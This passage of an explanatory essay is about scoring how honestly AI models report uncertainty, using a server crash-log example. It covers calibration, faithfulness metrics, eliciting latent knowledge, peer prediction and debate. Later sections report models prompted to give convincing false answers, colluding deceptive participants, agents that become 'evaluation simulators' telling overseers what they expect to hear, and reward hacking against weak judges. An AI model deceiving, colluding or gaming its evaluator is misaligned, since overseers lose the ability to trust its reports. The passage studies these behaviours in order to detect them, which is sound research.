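The models must also answer the same questions, because an average Brier score depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. Perfect foresight about the rare events would improve the average score only from about 0.149 to 0.125. A forecaster could gain as much by sorting the coin-flip questions into those with a 72% chance and those with a 28% one.

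A reference forecaster that receives only the model's evidence can help estimate the misuse. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a powerful model as the reference. A panel of engineers who had read only the log could also serve as one. If the panel scored 0.160 on the same crashes, the best achievable score would be no higher than that, apart from sampling error. The overconfident model's score of 0.170 would then include at least 0.010 of misuse. A weak reference gives a less useful limit. Forecasting the overall rate for every crash scores 0.24, so using that as the reference wouldn't reveal any misuse in this model.

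The panel's probabilities could also replace the outcomes as the target, but the panel may be biased. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the trade-off with simulated prediction markets, where market prices were less noisy estimates of the hidden probability than outcomes were, but more biased.

The evaluator can check for unused evidence by splitting the crashes for which the model gave the same probability according to a feature of the log. If the model gave a probability of 0.4 every time, but the cache was at fault in 73% of crashes with the feature and 14% of those without it, the model failed to use relevant evidence in the log. This comparison gives only a minimum for the resulting loss in accuracy, since the model may have failed to use other features too. *Beyond calibration* (2022) develops ways to estimate this loss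 for neural networks when the true probabilities are unknown.

Grouping similar probabilities can distort these estimates. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that the parts of the Brier score may then not add up to the actual score. In Aggarwal's data, a common measure of calibration error was 0.079 with five groups and 0.211 with ten. An evaluator should therefore choose the grouping in advance or use a method that doesn't need one.

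Simulated tasks avoid the problem because the evaluator can calculate the right probability. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models evidence over several turns and compared their changing beliefs with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Larger models accumulated evidence better, and their updates occasionally matched the ideal. An evaluator could also generate crash logs with known fault rates, though good results on them may not carry over to real logs.

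With many forecasts, a statistical model can estimate where the errors come from. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of one language model with different proper scores and tested them on 965 questions about news events. The copies trained on the log score and the Brier score performed almost identically, with Brier scores of 0.1653 and 0.1648. But their analysis suggests that the log-score copy improved largely by becoming less erratic, while the Brier-score copy made better use of information. Averaging repeated answers can reduce erratic errors, but it can't supply information that the model failed to extract. The breakdown relies on assumptions about how forecasts are distributed, and the improvements it implies differed slightly from the observed ones.

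## Comparing a hedge with the model's own uncertainty

The evaluator has to know where the fault was to score a report against the facts. If nobody finds out, the evaluator can still check whether the model's wording matches the model's confidence. The two don't match if the model says "might" when it is almost sure of a cache fault, or "is" when it is guessing. Researchers call a report *faithful* if its decisiveness matches the model's confidence in what it says.

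### Estimating confidence by asking again

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, estimate a model's confidence from repeated answers. They take a claim A from the model's response, put the same question to the model k more times, and have a judge model check which of the new answers contradict A. The model's *intrinsic confidence* in A is

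conf(A) = 1 − (number of new answers that contradict A) / k.

The researchers used k = 20. The judge ignores hedges and compares only the claims, so "Probably 1955" contradicts "1961". A vaguer answer doesn't count against a claim, since "Hawaii" is compatible with "Honolulu, Hawaii". On 100 examples, confidence based on the judge's verdicts correlated at 0.97 with confidence based on the researchers' own labels.

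MASK discards a belief if the model's answers to neutral prompts conflict. The comparison here measures how much they conflict, so a model whose answers vary between the cache and the disk still gets a score.

The choice of rule matters when some of the new answers are non-committal. Suppose five of them give a cache fault as the cause and 15 say that the log doesn't show the cause. None contradicts the claim that the cache was at fault, so a strict count of contradictions gives a confidence of 1. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) instead asks the judge whether each new answer supports the claim, which could give a confidence as low as 0.25.

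Twenty answers also give only a rough estimate. If a model avoids contradicting itself 70% of the time in the long run, the estimate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points.

### The faithfulness score

For a response that makes several claims,

faithfulness = 1 − average of |dec(A) − conf(A)|,

where dec(A) is the decisiveness of claim A, as rated by a judge model. Suppose the model makes three claims about the crash, and the evaluator asks again 20 times:

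| Claim | Decisiveness | Contradicting answers | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The log contains cache warnings." | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "The fault might be in the cache." | 0.5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| "The disk is healthy." | 1.0 | 9 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The average gap is 0.25, so the report's faithfulness is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the disk turned out to be failing. The report understated the model's confidence about the cache and overstated it about the disk, but the score counts both errors equally. An evaluator who cares more about overconfidence should also publish the gaps with their signs.

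### Averaging over confidence levels

A model that is usually confident can get a high plain average of these scores without ever hedging. If its average confidence is 0.95, it would score 0.95. Yona and colleagues therefore introduced *conditional mean faithful generation* (cMFG). The evaluator sorts the responses into ten bins by confidence, averages the faithfulness scores in each bin, and then averages the ten results. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5 on cMFG, because its wording fits the most confident bin but is almost completely wrong for the least confident one.

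Researchers usually describe 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence. This is true of a model that never hedges, but other kinds of unrelated wording score higher. If every claim has the same decisiveness d, and the model's confidence covers the whole range from 0 to 1, then

cMFG = 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²)/2.

A model that attached "probable", which people read as about 0.68, to every claim would score 0.72. One that attached "may", read as about 0.50, would score 0.75, even though its wording would not show which claims it is more confident in. Wording that is unrelated to the model's confidence can't average more than 0.75, so a score above that is enough to show that the hedges follow the model's confidence. For lower scores, the evaluator also needs the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

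Empty bins are another problem. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, point out that a perfectly faithful model whose confidence never falls below 0.6 scores poorly if the evaluator fills the unused bins with an assumed value. With 0.5 in each of the six empty bins, it would score only 0.7. Their replacement, cMFG*, averages only over the range of confidence that the model shows. But this raises the score for wording every claim equally decisively. For a model whose confidence runs from 0.6 to 1, giving every claim a decisiveness of 0.8 would score 0.9. Scores on the two measures are therefore not comparable.

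### Results from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on short factual questions. The models never hedged when given an ordinary prompt, even when they gave conflicting answers to the same question, and their cMFG scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. When the models were told to hedge if uncertain, the best score rose to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra, but the models often hedged when they were confident and answered without hedging when they were uncertain.

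Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions in 2025. For 14 of the models, average decisiveness across the question sets had no statistically significant correlation with average confidence. They then tried prompts that told models they were good at sensing their own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges to use. On questions from PopQA, which often asks about obscure people and works, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a simple instruction and 0.75 with both additions. It scored 0.68 to 0.69 with the example hedges alone and 0.72 with the talk of self-awareness alone. Human raters preferred the new answers 83% of the time. The scores don't show how much of the improvement came from better-placed hedges and how much from more moderate wording.

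Methods designed to make confidence match accuracy didn't help much, and some made results worse. One prompting method, which asks the model to list facts and reflect on them before answering, lowered GPT-4o mini's PopQA score from 0.57 to 0.21.

Fine-tuning has produced better evidence of a link. The method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* samples ten answers to each question, adds a hedge to each answer according to how well it agrees with the others, and trains the model on the results, all without using the correct answers. Training lowered the models' accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, and one of them scored almost as well on two question sets it hadn't trained on.

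| Models and method | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Five models in 2024, ordinary prompt | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| The same models, told to hedge when uncertain | 0.51 to 0.70 |
| 16 models in 2025, ordinary prompt, average of ten question sets | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| The same models, best simple prompt for each question set | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| Four models, prompts about self-awareness plus example hedges, PopQA | 0.63 to 0.75 |
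| Three small models, fine-tuned to weave hedges into answers, PopQA | 0.71 to 0.79 |
| For comparison: "may" in every claim | 0.75 |

A model can score well and still give answers that readers misunderstand. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, one fine-tuned model replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley did. This was its best guess, but most readers would think it was ruling him out. The training data used "impossible" for any confidence up to 0.1, and the model described about a third of its PopQA answers as impossible. An engineer who read "it is impossible that the fault is in the cache" would look elsewhere, even though the cache was the model's best guess. "My best guess is the cache, but it's probably wrong" would express the same low confidence more usefully.

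In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train the confidence and the wording separately. The model learns to attach a confidence score to each sentence, and it gets a higher reward when that score is closer to the confidence estimated from repeated answers. It also predicts how faithful its scores are, and training gives extra weight to faithful responses for which this prediction was accurate. Another model then turns the scores into hedges suited to the reader. The extra feedback improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning while preserving accuracy.

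A model rewarded for faithfulness can close the gap between its hedging and its uncertainty by changing its answers instead of its hedging. For example, a model that learned to blame the cache every time, without hedging, would be perfectly faithful. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues also reward correct answers, which should discourage this. The fine-tuning study checked for it directly and found that the mix of answers hardly changed.

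*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, May 2026) gives typical cMFG scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models. Yona, Geva and Matias interpret these scores as showing a weak link between wording and confidence, but a model could get such scores even if its wording had no link to its confidence.

### Reasoning models

Two runs of a reasoning model rarely contain the same steps, so Gani and colleagues keep everything up to a given step, have the model continue from there ten times, and count how many continuations agree with the original step. They also estimate confidence from the probabilities of the words the model generates and from its activations.

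The three estimates of confidence often differ for the same text. DeepSeek-R1-8B was more faithful than QwQ-32B according to word probabilities (0.784 against 0.759) and activations (0.771 against 0.734), but slightly less faithful according to repeated sampling (0.660 against 0.674). Decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on word probabilities, but at only 0.10 with confidence based on sampling. A ranking of models by faithfulness may therefore depend on how the evaluator measures confidence.

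Training a model to reason can make its wording less decisive without lowering its internal confidence. On graduate-level science questions, such training lowered the decisiveness of a Llama model's reasoning steps from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence estimated from activations rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. Its faithfulness score (cMFG*) fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Prompts that had helped ordinary models made almost no difference to reasoning models. These scores cover only the reasoning steps, so they don't show whether the final answer, which may be all the engineer reads, is hedged faithfully.

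### Whether the judge hears what people hear

All these scores depend on a judge model's estimate of decisiveness. When Liu, Yona and colleagues applied the 2024 judging method to 300 short hedged answers, its ratings correlated only 0.21 with human ratings. Their own method reached 0.67 on those answers and 0.68 on 800 longer texts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, Gani and colleagues got 0.88 on short answers but only 0.63 on longer texts.

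Judges have clearly improved on single hedged facts. Longer texts are harder, partly because their human ratings measure how assertive the writing is. That isn't quite the same as the probability a reader would give the claim, since an angry paragraph can sound assertive without convincing anyone. The original 2024 scores deserve some caution, but the finding that models never hedged when given an ordinary prompt doesn't depend on fine judgments of wording.

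### Reading each model's hedges by its own usage

A model may use "might" differently from people but still use it consistently. If it says "might" whenever its confidence is about 0.8, an evaluator who knew this could still read its reports correctly. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this idea on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions. For each model and question set, they calculated the average intrinsic confidence of the sentences containing a given hedge. They used these averages to predict the model's confidence in new sentences.

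Within one question set, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. When the researchers applied averages from one set to another, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. For several models, the same hedge went with higher confidence on question sets where the model was more accurate, so "might" could indicate a different level of confidence about a server log than about a legal contract.

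Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges differed little in average confidence, with a standard deviation of only 8% of the mean. If every hedge means almost the same thing, predictions carry over easily, but the reader learns very little from the choice of hedge.

Models seemed to rank their hedges consistently across question sets, with a correlation of at least 0.68 for most models. Much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it held steady for one small model.

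An evaluator could still build a dictionary of what one model's hedges mean in a single task, such as writing crash reports, and check it on reports not used to build it. The dictionary would help software that processes the reports. The engineer would need to see it too, or she would keep giving "might" its ordinary meaning.

### Faithful reports that are wrong or unsupported

If the model gives the cache as the cause in all 20 new answers and reports flatly that "the fault is in the cache", its report is perfectly faithful, but it is false if the disk was failing. All the answers come from the same training and prompt, so the model can make the same error every time, and asking again can't expose it. If the engineer mentions in her prompt that she suspects the cache, every new answer may repeat her suspicion.

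The score also doesn't measure whether the evidence justified the confidence. A model that based its answer on the log and a model that always gives caches as the cause could give identical answers and get the same score. To tell them apart, the evaluator would have to change the log and see whether the answers change.

This score can also penalize an apt hedge. Suppose a model thinks there is a 60% chance that a fault is in the cache, and it always reports its best guess, "the fault might be in the cache". Because it names the cache every time, its measured confidence is 1, and "might" looks like needless hedging, with a gap of 0.5 between stated and measured confidence. Training on this score would teach the model to drop the hedge. Repeated answers reveal a model's probability only if it names each cause as often as it thinks that cause is likely. An evaluator can check for this problem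 by also asking the model for a probability under neutral questioning.

Even when a model varies its answers, the result depends on *temperature*, which controls how random its output is. If the answer depends on a single choice between "cache" at 60% and "disk" at 40%, halving the temperature raises the share of "cache" to 69%. At zero, the model outputs "cache" every time. Evaluators should therefore fix the temperature and report it.

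### The case for faithfulness

Yona, Geva and Matias accept that a faithful model can be confidently wrong. They call such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. They argue that a model often can't tell which of its answers are false, but it always contains the information needed to report its own uncertainty. Faithfulness is therefore a part of honesty that a model can in principle achieve however little it knows.

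They support this with studies of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the right one typically has the higher confidence 70% to 85% of the time. They simulated a model at the low end of that range that got 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its errors to 5% by declining to answer, the model had to give up 52% of its right answers. A model that hedges its doubtful answers instead of withholding them can keep all the right ones.

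Yona, Aharoni and Geva add a case where calibration and honesty conflict. A model trained on conspiracy theories may be sure of a falsehood. To be calibrated, it would have to say "I think so, but I'm really not sure", which would misrepresent what it believes.

This is a good defence of faithfulness as a test of honesty, although a model can't necessarily use the information it contains. Yona, Geva and Matias warn that a model might learn to imitate honest hedging by relying on superficial cues, for instance by hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. The training results suggest that models can do better than that, mostly on short factual questions. For the engineer, a faithful "might" means that the model could well answer differently if she asked again. Whether that should affect her decision about the cache depends on how often the answers the model gives consistently are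 right, and she needs past repair records to find out.

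## Scoring when the model knows more than the evaluator

Sometimes there are no repair records. Suppose the model inspected the running server and then restarted it, which wiped the evidence. If it tells the engineer that "the fault might be in the cache", nobody can check, and asking the model again wouldn't settle whether it was right.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. People use it to choose actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looked fine whatever was really happening. The model would have to account for the tampering to predict the footage, but the footage would not show it. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a model to report such facts.

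The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two kinds of model using an example in which a camera films a diamond. In one world the diamond is safe, and in another a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera to show it still in place. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would believe, so it gives the same answers in both worlds. A "direct translator" reports what the model itself takes to have happened, so it can say that the diamond is gone. The two agree wherever people judge the footage correctly, which makes them hard to tell apart in training.

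The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. For example, a model might represent the server in terms that match no component an engineer would recognise. It would then be unclear how to answer "was it the cache?" honestly.

### Truthful and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues state the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams draw arrows from causes to effects among the variables in a situation, including the model's answer and its reward. The variables with arrows into the answer are those the model can observe. All others are *latent* for the model, and the evaluator has latent variables too.

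Two parties can have the same evidence without knowing the same things. In one example, a drone and its operator receive the same laser-scanner readings, but only the drone can work out the size and distance of the objects. Giving an evaluator all of the model's evidence may therefore not be enough to judge whether the model's reported beliefs are correct.

Suppose someone asks about a variable Y and the model answers y. The answer is *truthful* if Y = y. It is *honest* if, for every other possible value y′,

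P(Y = y | what the model observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the model observes),

where P is the model's own probability. An honest answer is therefore the model's best guess, or one of them if there is a tie.

Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful behaviour coincide if the model's observations settle the question and the model is capable enough. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent must have an almost accurate causal model of its environment if it performs almost optimally under every change to that environment. When the observations settle the question, an accurate causal model gives the true answer a probability of 1. An agent whose probability is off by less than 0.5 gives the true answer a probability above 0.5, so its best guess is right.

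Friedl and colleagues prove that their condition on observations, being "in a position to correctly guess", requires the observations to determine the answer with certainty. This is stricter than the name may suggest. For example, a log that leaves a 73% chance of a cache fault doesn't qualify. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases where a model ought to hedge.

Rewarding true answers can still encourage honesty when the model knows more than the evaluator. If a perfect video review checks all of a referee's calls and he is paid for each correct one, he does best by calling whatever he thinks is most likely. But this only works if the review is reliable.

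### Mistakes in the feedback

Friedl and colleagues use code review to show what happens when the model knows more than the evaluator. An agent labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and earns a reward of 1 if its label matches a human engineer's and 0 if it doesn't. To add invented numbers, suppose that 90% of the code with a certain timing pattern is faulty, but the engineer labels 80% of it correct. The agent then earns an average of 0.2 for honestly labeling this code incorrect and 0.8 for labeling it correct.

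This is a *learnable mistake*, meaning that, given what the agent observes, the engineer's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. A judge model with outdated knowledge makes such mistakes too, because it predictably rejects current answers. An agent is "robustly capable" if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every change to its environment. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the training feedback contains learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent becomes an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer it expects the evaluator to believe. Such an agent repeats the engineer's opinion back to her even when its observations suggest she is wrong.

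Random mistakes do less harm. If the engineer mislabelled a random 10% of the code, "incorrect" would score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the honest answer would still score highest.

### Why perfect feedback is not enough

Now suppose all the training code is simple and the engineer labels every piece correctly. An agent that aims to label code correctly earns the same reward as one that aims to predict her labels. If the agent receives code after training with failures too subtle for her to notice, it will report them only if it aims to label code correctly.

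Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method is indifferent between agents that perform equally well in training, it can't rule out the evaluation simulator. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not how likely it is. Real training might favour honesty, perhaps because the truth about code is simpler to learn than an engineer's blind spots, or it might favour the simulator. The result covers only methods that judge an agent by its behaviour. Feedback based on a model's activations could in principle distinguish an honest agent from the simulator, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this. Training a model to confess to false answers doesn't obviously escape the problem, since someone still has to decide which confessions to reward.

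The theorems on capable agents and learnable mistakes rest on several assumptions:

- The agent makes one decision and receives one reward.
- The best behaviour depends on the circumstances.
- The answer affects the reward directly, not by changing the world. This fails if the engineer replaces the cache on the model's advice and then scores the model by whether the crashes stop.

The framework also assumes that the agent and the evaluator represent the world with the same variables, that questions are unambiguous, and that the agent makes no mistakes about what it observes. Assuming shared variables sets aside the center's core difficulty, but the impossibility results hold even in this easier setting. The assumption that the agent makes no mistakes is more questionable, since a less capable model might never learn the engineer's blind spots.

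### Agents that give weight to several answers

Under this definition, a model that says "the fault is in the cache" is equally honest whether it is 51% or 99% sure, because the cache is its best guess either way. In an appendix, Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that an agent considering several possible values could interpret a question as asking whether there is a value it believes, what probability it gives to each value, what the expected value is, or what its best guess is. They choose the best guess because it is conceptually simpler and because language models mostly make plain assertions. The other interpretations would need different definitions of honesty.

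This choice matters for hedged reports. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a disk fault and 40% to a cache fault, and reports that "the fault might be in the cache". An evaluator who removed the hedge and applied the best-guess definition would call the report dishonest, because the model's best guess is the disk. If the question asks for the probability of a cache fault, 40% is the honest answer.

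Asking for probabilities also makes random mistakes in the feedback more harmful. In the code-review example, these mistakes change which probability gets the best expected Brier score, even though they don't change the best answer. An evaluator who trains models to report probabilities therefore needs more reliable feedback than one who trains them to give best guesses.

Friedl and colleagues note that proper scoring rules take a full set of probabilities. They cite a proof by Heinrich that no proper scoring rule can elicit only the most likely value, but that proof concerns continuous quantities. With a short list of components, giving one point for naming the right one is enough to elicit the most likely component, if the evaluator knows which one was right.

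### How peer prediction works

Peer prediction does without an answer key by scoring each answer on how well it helps to predict other answers. Economists developed it for situations such as paying online workers for honest ratings. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models as follows:

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
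2. One participant is chosen as the source and another as the target.
3. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the target's exact answer, once without seeing the source's answer and once after reading it.
4. The source scores log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).
5. The program repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, and combines each source's scores.

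The expert first sees three earlier questions and the participants' answers, so it can learn how they tend to answer. Despite the name, the expert can be much weaker than the participants.

Suppose two models studied the same server, and the source concluded that the fault was in the cache. In such cases, the target says "cache" 80% of the time and "disk" 20% of the time. Before reading the source's answer, the expert thinks the two are equally likely.

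| Source's answer | Expert's new probability that the target says "cache" | Score if the target says "cache" | Score if the target says "disk" | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The cache" (honest) | 0.8 | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.19 |
| "Something in the server" (vague) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The disk" (a lie) | 0.2 | −0.92 | 0.47 | −0.64 |

The honest answer wins, although nobody knows where the fault was. A vague answer earns nothing because it doesn't help the expert.

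The same formula can reward a source for hedging when it is unsure. Suppose the source is sure of its answer half the time and unsure the other half, and the target agrees with it in 95% of the sure cases but only 65% of the unsure ones. If the source says "is" when it is sure and "might be" when it isn't, and the expert understands the difference, the source's average score rises from 0.19 to 0.27. Qiu and colleagues compared honest answers with deceptive ones, not hedged answers with plain ones, so it is unknown whether real experts would respond to hedges this way.

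### What the theory guarantees

If all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can raise its expected score by being the only one to change its strategy. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score, but some give the same one. For example, if every model swapped the words "cache" and "disk", and the experts expected this, the scores would stay the same because each answer would be just as informative about the others.

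Real models don't share the same prior beliefs. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the pools of participants and experts are large and their beliefs come from the same population. Their formula requires about 720 participants and 720 experts when there are four possible answers, the tolerance is 0.1, the guarantee has a 95% chance of holding, and the combined constants that measure how much beliefs vary equal 1. The experiments used only a handful of participants, so they provide evidence about how the method works in practice but don't test this guarantee.

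### Results against stronger models

The experiments used 37,079 questions on 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine, and the scoring did not use the correct answers. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert that produced the scores, SmolLM-135M, was about 60 times smaller than the model being trained. Training on an ordinary judge's ratings worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

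Another experiment tested whether the scores could distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. Copies of the same model were told either to answer honestly or to give convincing false answers, and another prompt removed caveats that might reveal the deception. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction tended to improve as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

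A plausible explanation for this counterintuitive result is that a weaker expert relies more on the source. An expert that can solve the question itself can also predict the target's answer fairly well, so the source makes little difference. A false answer does more damage to a weaker expert's prediction, which lowers the source's score more. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, the honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B outscored the deceptive one on 79% of questions. When the participants were copies of SmolLM-360M itself, the figure was 54%.

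The pattern did not always hold. With Qwen2.5-3B as the expert, the honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B won only 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. The pattern did hold for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive. But the models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, and far more capable ones might exploit the score.

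Detecting deception is also different from detecting mistakes. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. For ordinary judges of the same sizes, it rose from −0.02 to 0.24. They explain that correlations with a right-or-wrong variable are bound to be low, but this doesn't explain why the correlation with the larger expert is negative. An evaluator with a capable judge it can trust should probably use that judge instead.

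With results averaged by subject, the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.50 overall. It was above 0.75 in mathematics, physics and biology, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. Server diagnosis also involves a lot of reasoning, so the method may work there, but an evaluator would first need to test it on crashes with known causes.

### Objections to peer prediction

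Peer prediction may just reward agreement with the majority. If the cache warnings mislead every model, the answer "cache" will predict the other models' answers very well. Qiu and colleagues tested this on models from different families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones, and found similar trends. They also argue that a better-informed source can predict other models' mistakes. For example, a source that says "the disk is failing, though the log is full of cache warnings" gives the expert a reason to expect "cache" from models that saw only the log.

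This reply works only if the source gives an explanation the expert can follow. An answer of just "the disk" would still score badly. If none of the models had inspected the disk, they could all make the same mistake, and comparing their answers would not reveal it.

Collusion is a more serious problem, because the theorems cover only cases where one participant deviates at a time. In tests with four Llama participants and Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored better. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest participants still scored better when half the participants were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three of the four were. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general protection against collusion. Copies of one model might tell the same lie without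 communicating, so participants from different developers would be safer.

Peer prediction also gives only relative scores, so it can rank one model's answers above another's but can't show that either model's answers are true. Qiu and colleagues reply that developers often only need to know whether a new version is better than the last one, and that many comparisons can be combined into a rating like those used in chess. That is a fair defence for choosing between models, but it doesn't help the engineer decide whether to replace the cache.

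### Debate before a judge who lacks the source text

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides which is right. Each debater has a reason to point out what the other omits. Many experiments use QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages such as short stories. The debaters read the passage, while the judge sees only their arguments. In the crash-log case, a judge who hadn't seen the log would hear one model argue for the cache and the other for the disk.

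Earlier studies found that when debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, debate led to better verdicts than *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer. Results were less consistent when the judge had the same information as the debaters, according to a review of this work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

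Part of debate's benefit may be that debaters find the relevant passages. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judge models that couldn't see the source did worse, and paying 10 to 17 times as much for a better judge didn't make up for it. Showing judges about a tenth of the source, the part closest to the claims being checked, provided almost all the benefit. If an evaluator has the log, giving the judge the relevant lines may therefore help more than buying a stronger judge.

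Choosing those lines is harder when only the models have the log, but opposing debaters could help. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) tested whether more persuasive debaters would help or mislead a judge that hadn't read the story they were debating. They repeatedly kept the prompts that won the most debates and generated variations on them. In one test, a prompt's persuasiveness rating correlated at 0.89 with the judge's accuracy when two debaters using that prompt argued against each other.

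This evidence for debate is weaker than it looks. The test used only ten questions, and the prompts included a group the researchers had deliberately kept bad at debating, which probably raised the correlation. In a separate run with 100 questions, prompts based on rational argument led for most of the experiment, but deceptive prompts overtook them in the last two rounds.

The newest test with human judges is also discouraging. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story they hadn't read. One model accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as extra length, unnecessary jargon or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether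 or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick changed the verdict of at least one of six judge models, so tricks that weren't selected this way might have less effect.

People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the two groups were the same size, overall accuracy would be about 52%, barely above chance. The researchers attribute the difference to speaking order, but they used only four stories and kept the order the same in every debate about a given story. The culprits may have been easier to identify in the two stories where the truthful side spoke first.

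Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. This doesn't prove that directing people to physical evidence would help, since more careful readers may look for it anyway. The debaters had instructions not to invent facts. A dishonest debater could make up a log entry, and a judge without the log would have only the opponent's denial to weigh against it.

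### When the judge lacks ability rather than text

Debate has done better in some recent studies where the judge's disadvantage was a lack of expertise. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments before non-experts, about half of whom began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. Among weaker models acting as judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance.

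Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation for such mixed results. On programming and logic problems, a critic helped the judge in three of five pairs of models. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique provided most of the benefit, so an evaluator may not need a full debate. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but an evaluator can easily test for both conditions on problems with known answers.

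Debate can also make it harder for a model to learn to exploit a judge's mistakes during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker judge. Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy declined after an early peak. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. However, the critic also exploited the judge in early runs, winning almost every time by writing at length, until the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words.

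### Using debate for the crash report

The verdict of a debate over the crash log is better evidence of whether the log supports a cache fault than of whether the cache was at fault. If the log never mentions the disk, neither debater can quote evidence from it that the disk was failing.

To grade the model's hedge, the evaluator could ask the debate's judge for the probability of a cache fault given the log, instead of a winner, and compare that probability with the model's "might". Ordinary code could check that every quoted line appears in the log. The evaluator could also run each debate twice, with the speaking order reversed the second time. If the two probabilities differed greatly, the judge would be responding to the order of the arguments, and neither probability would be a safe standard for grading the hedge.

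## Scoring what a model says about itself

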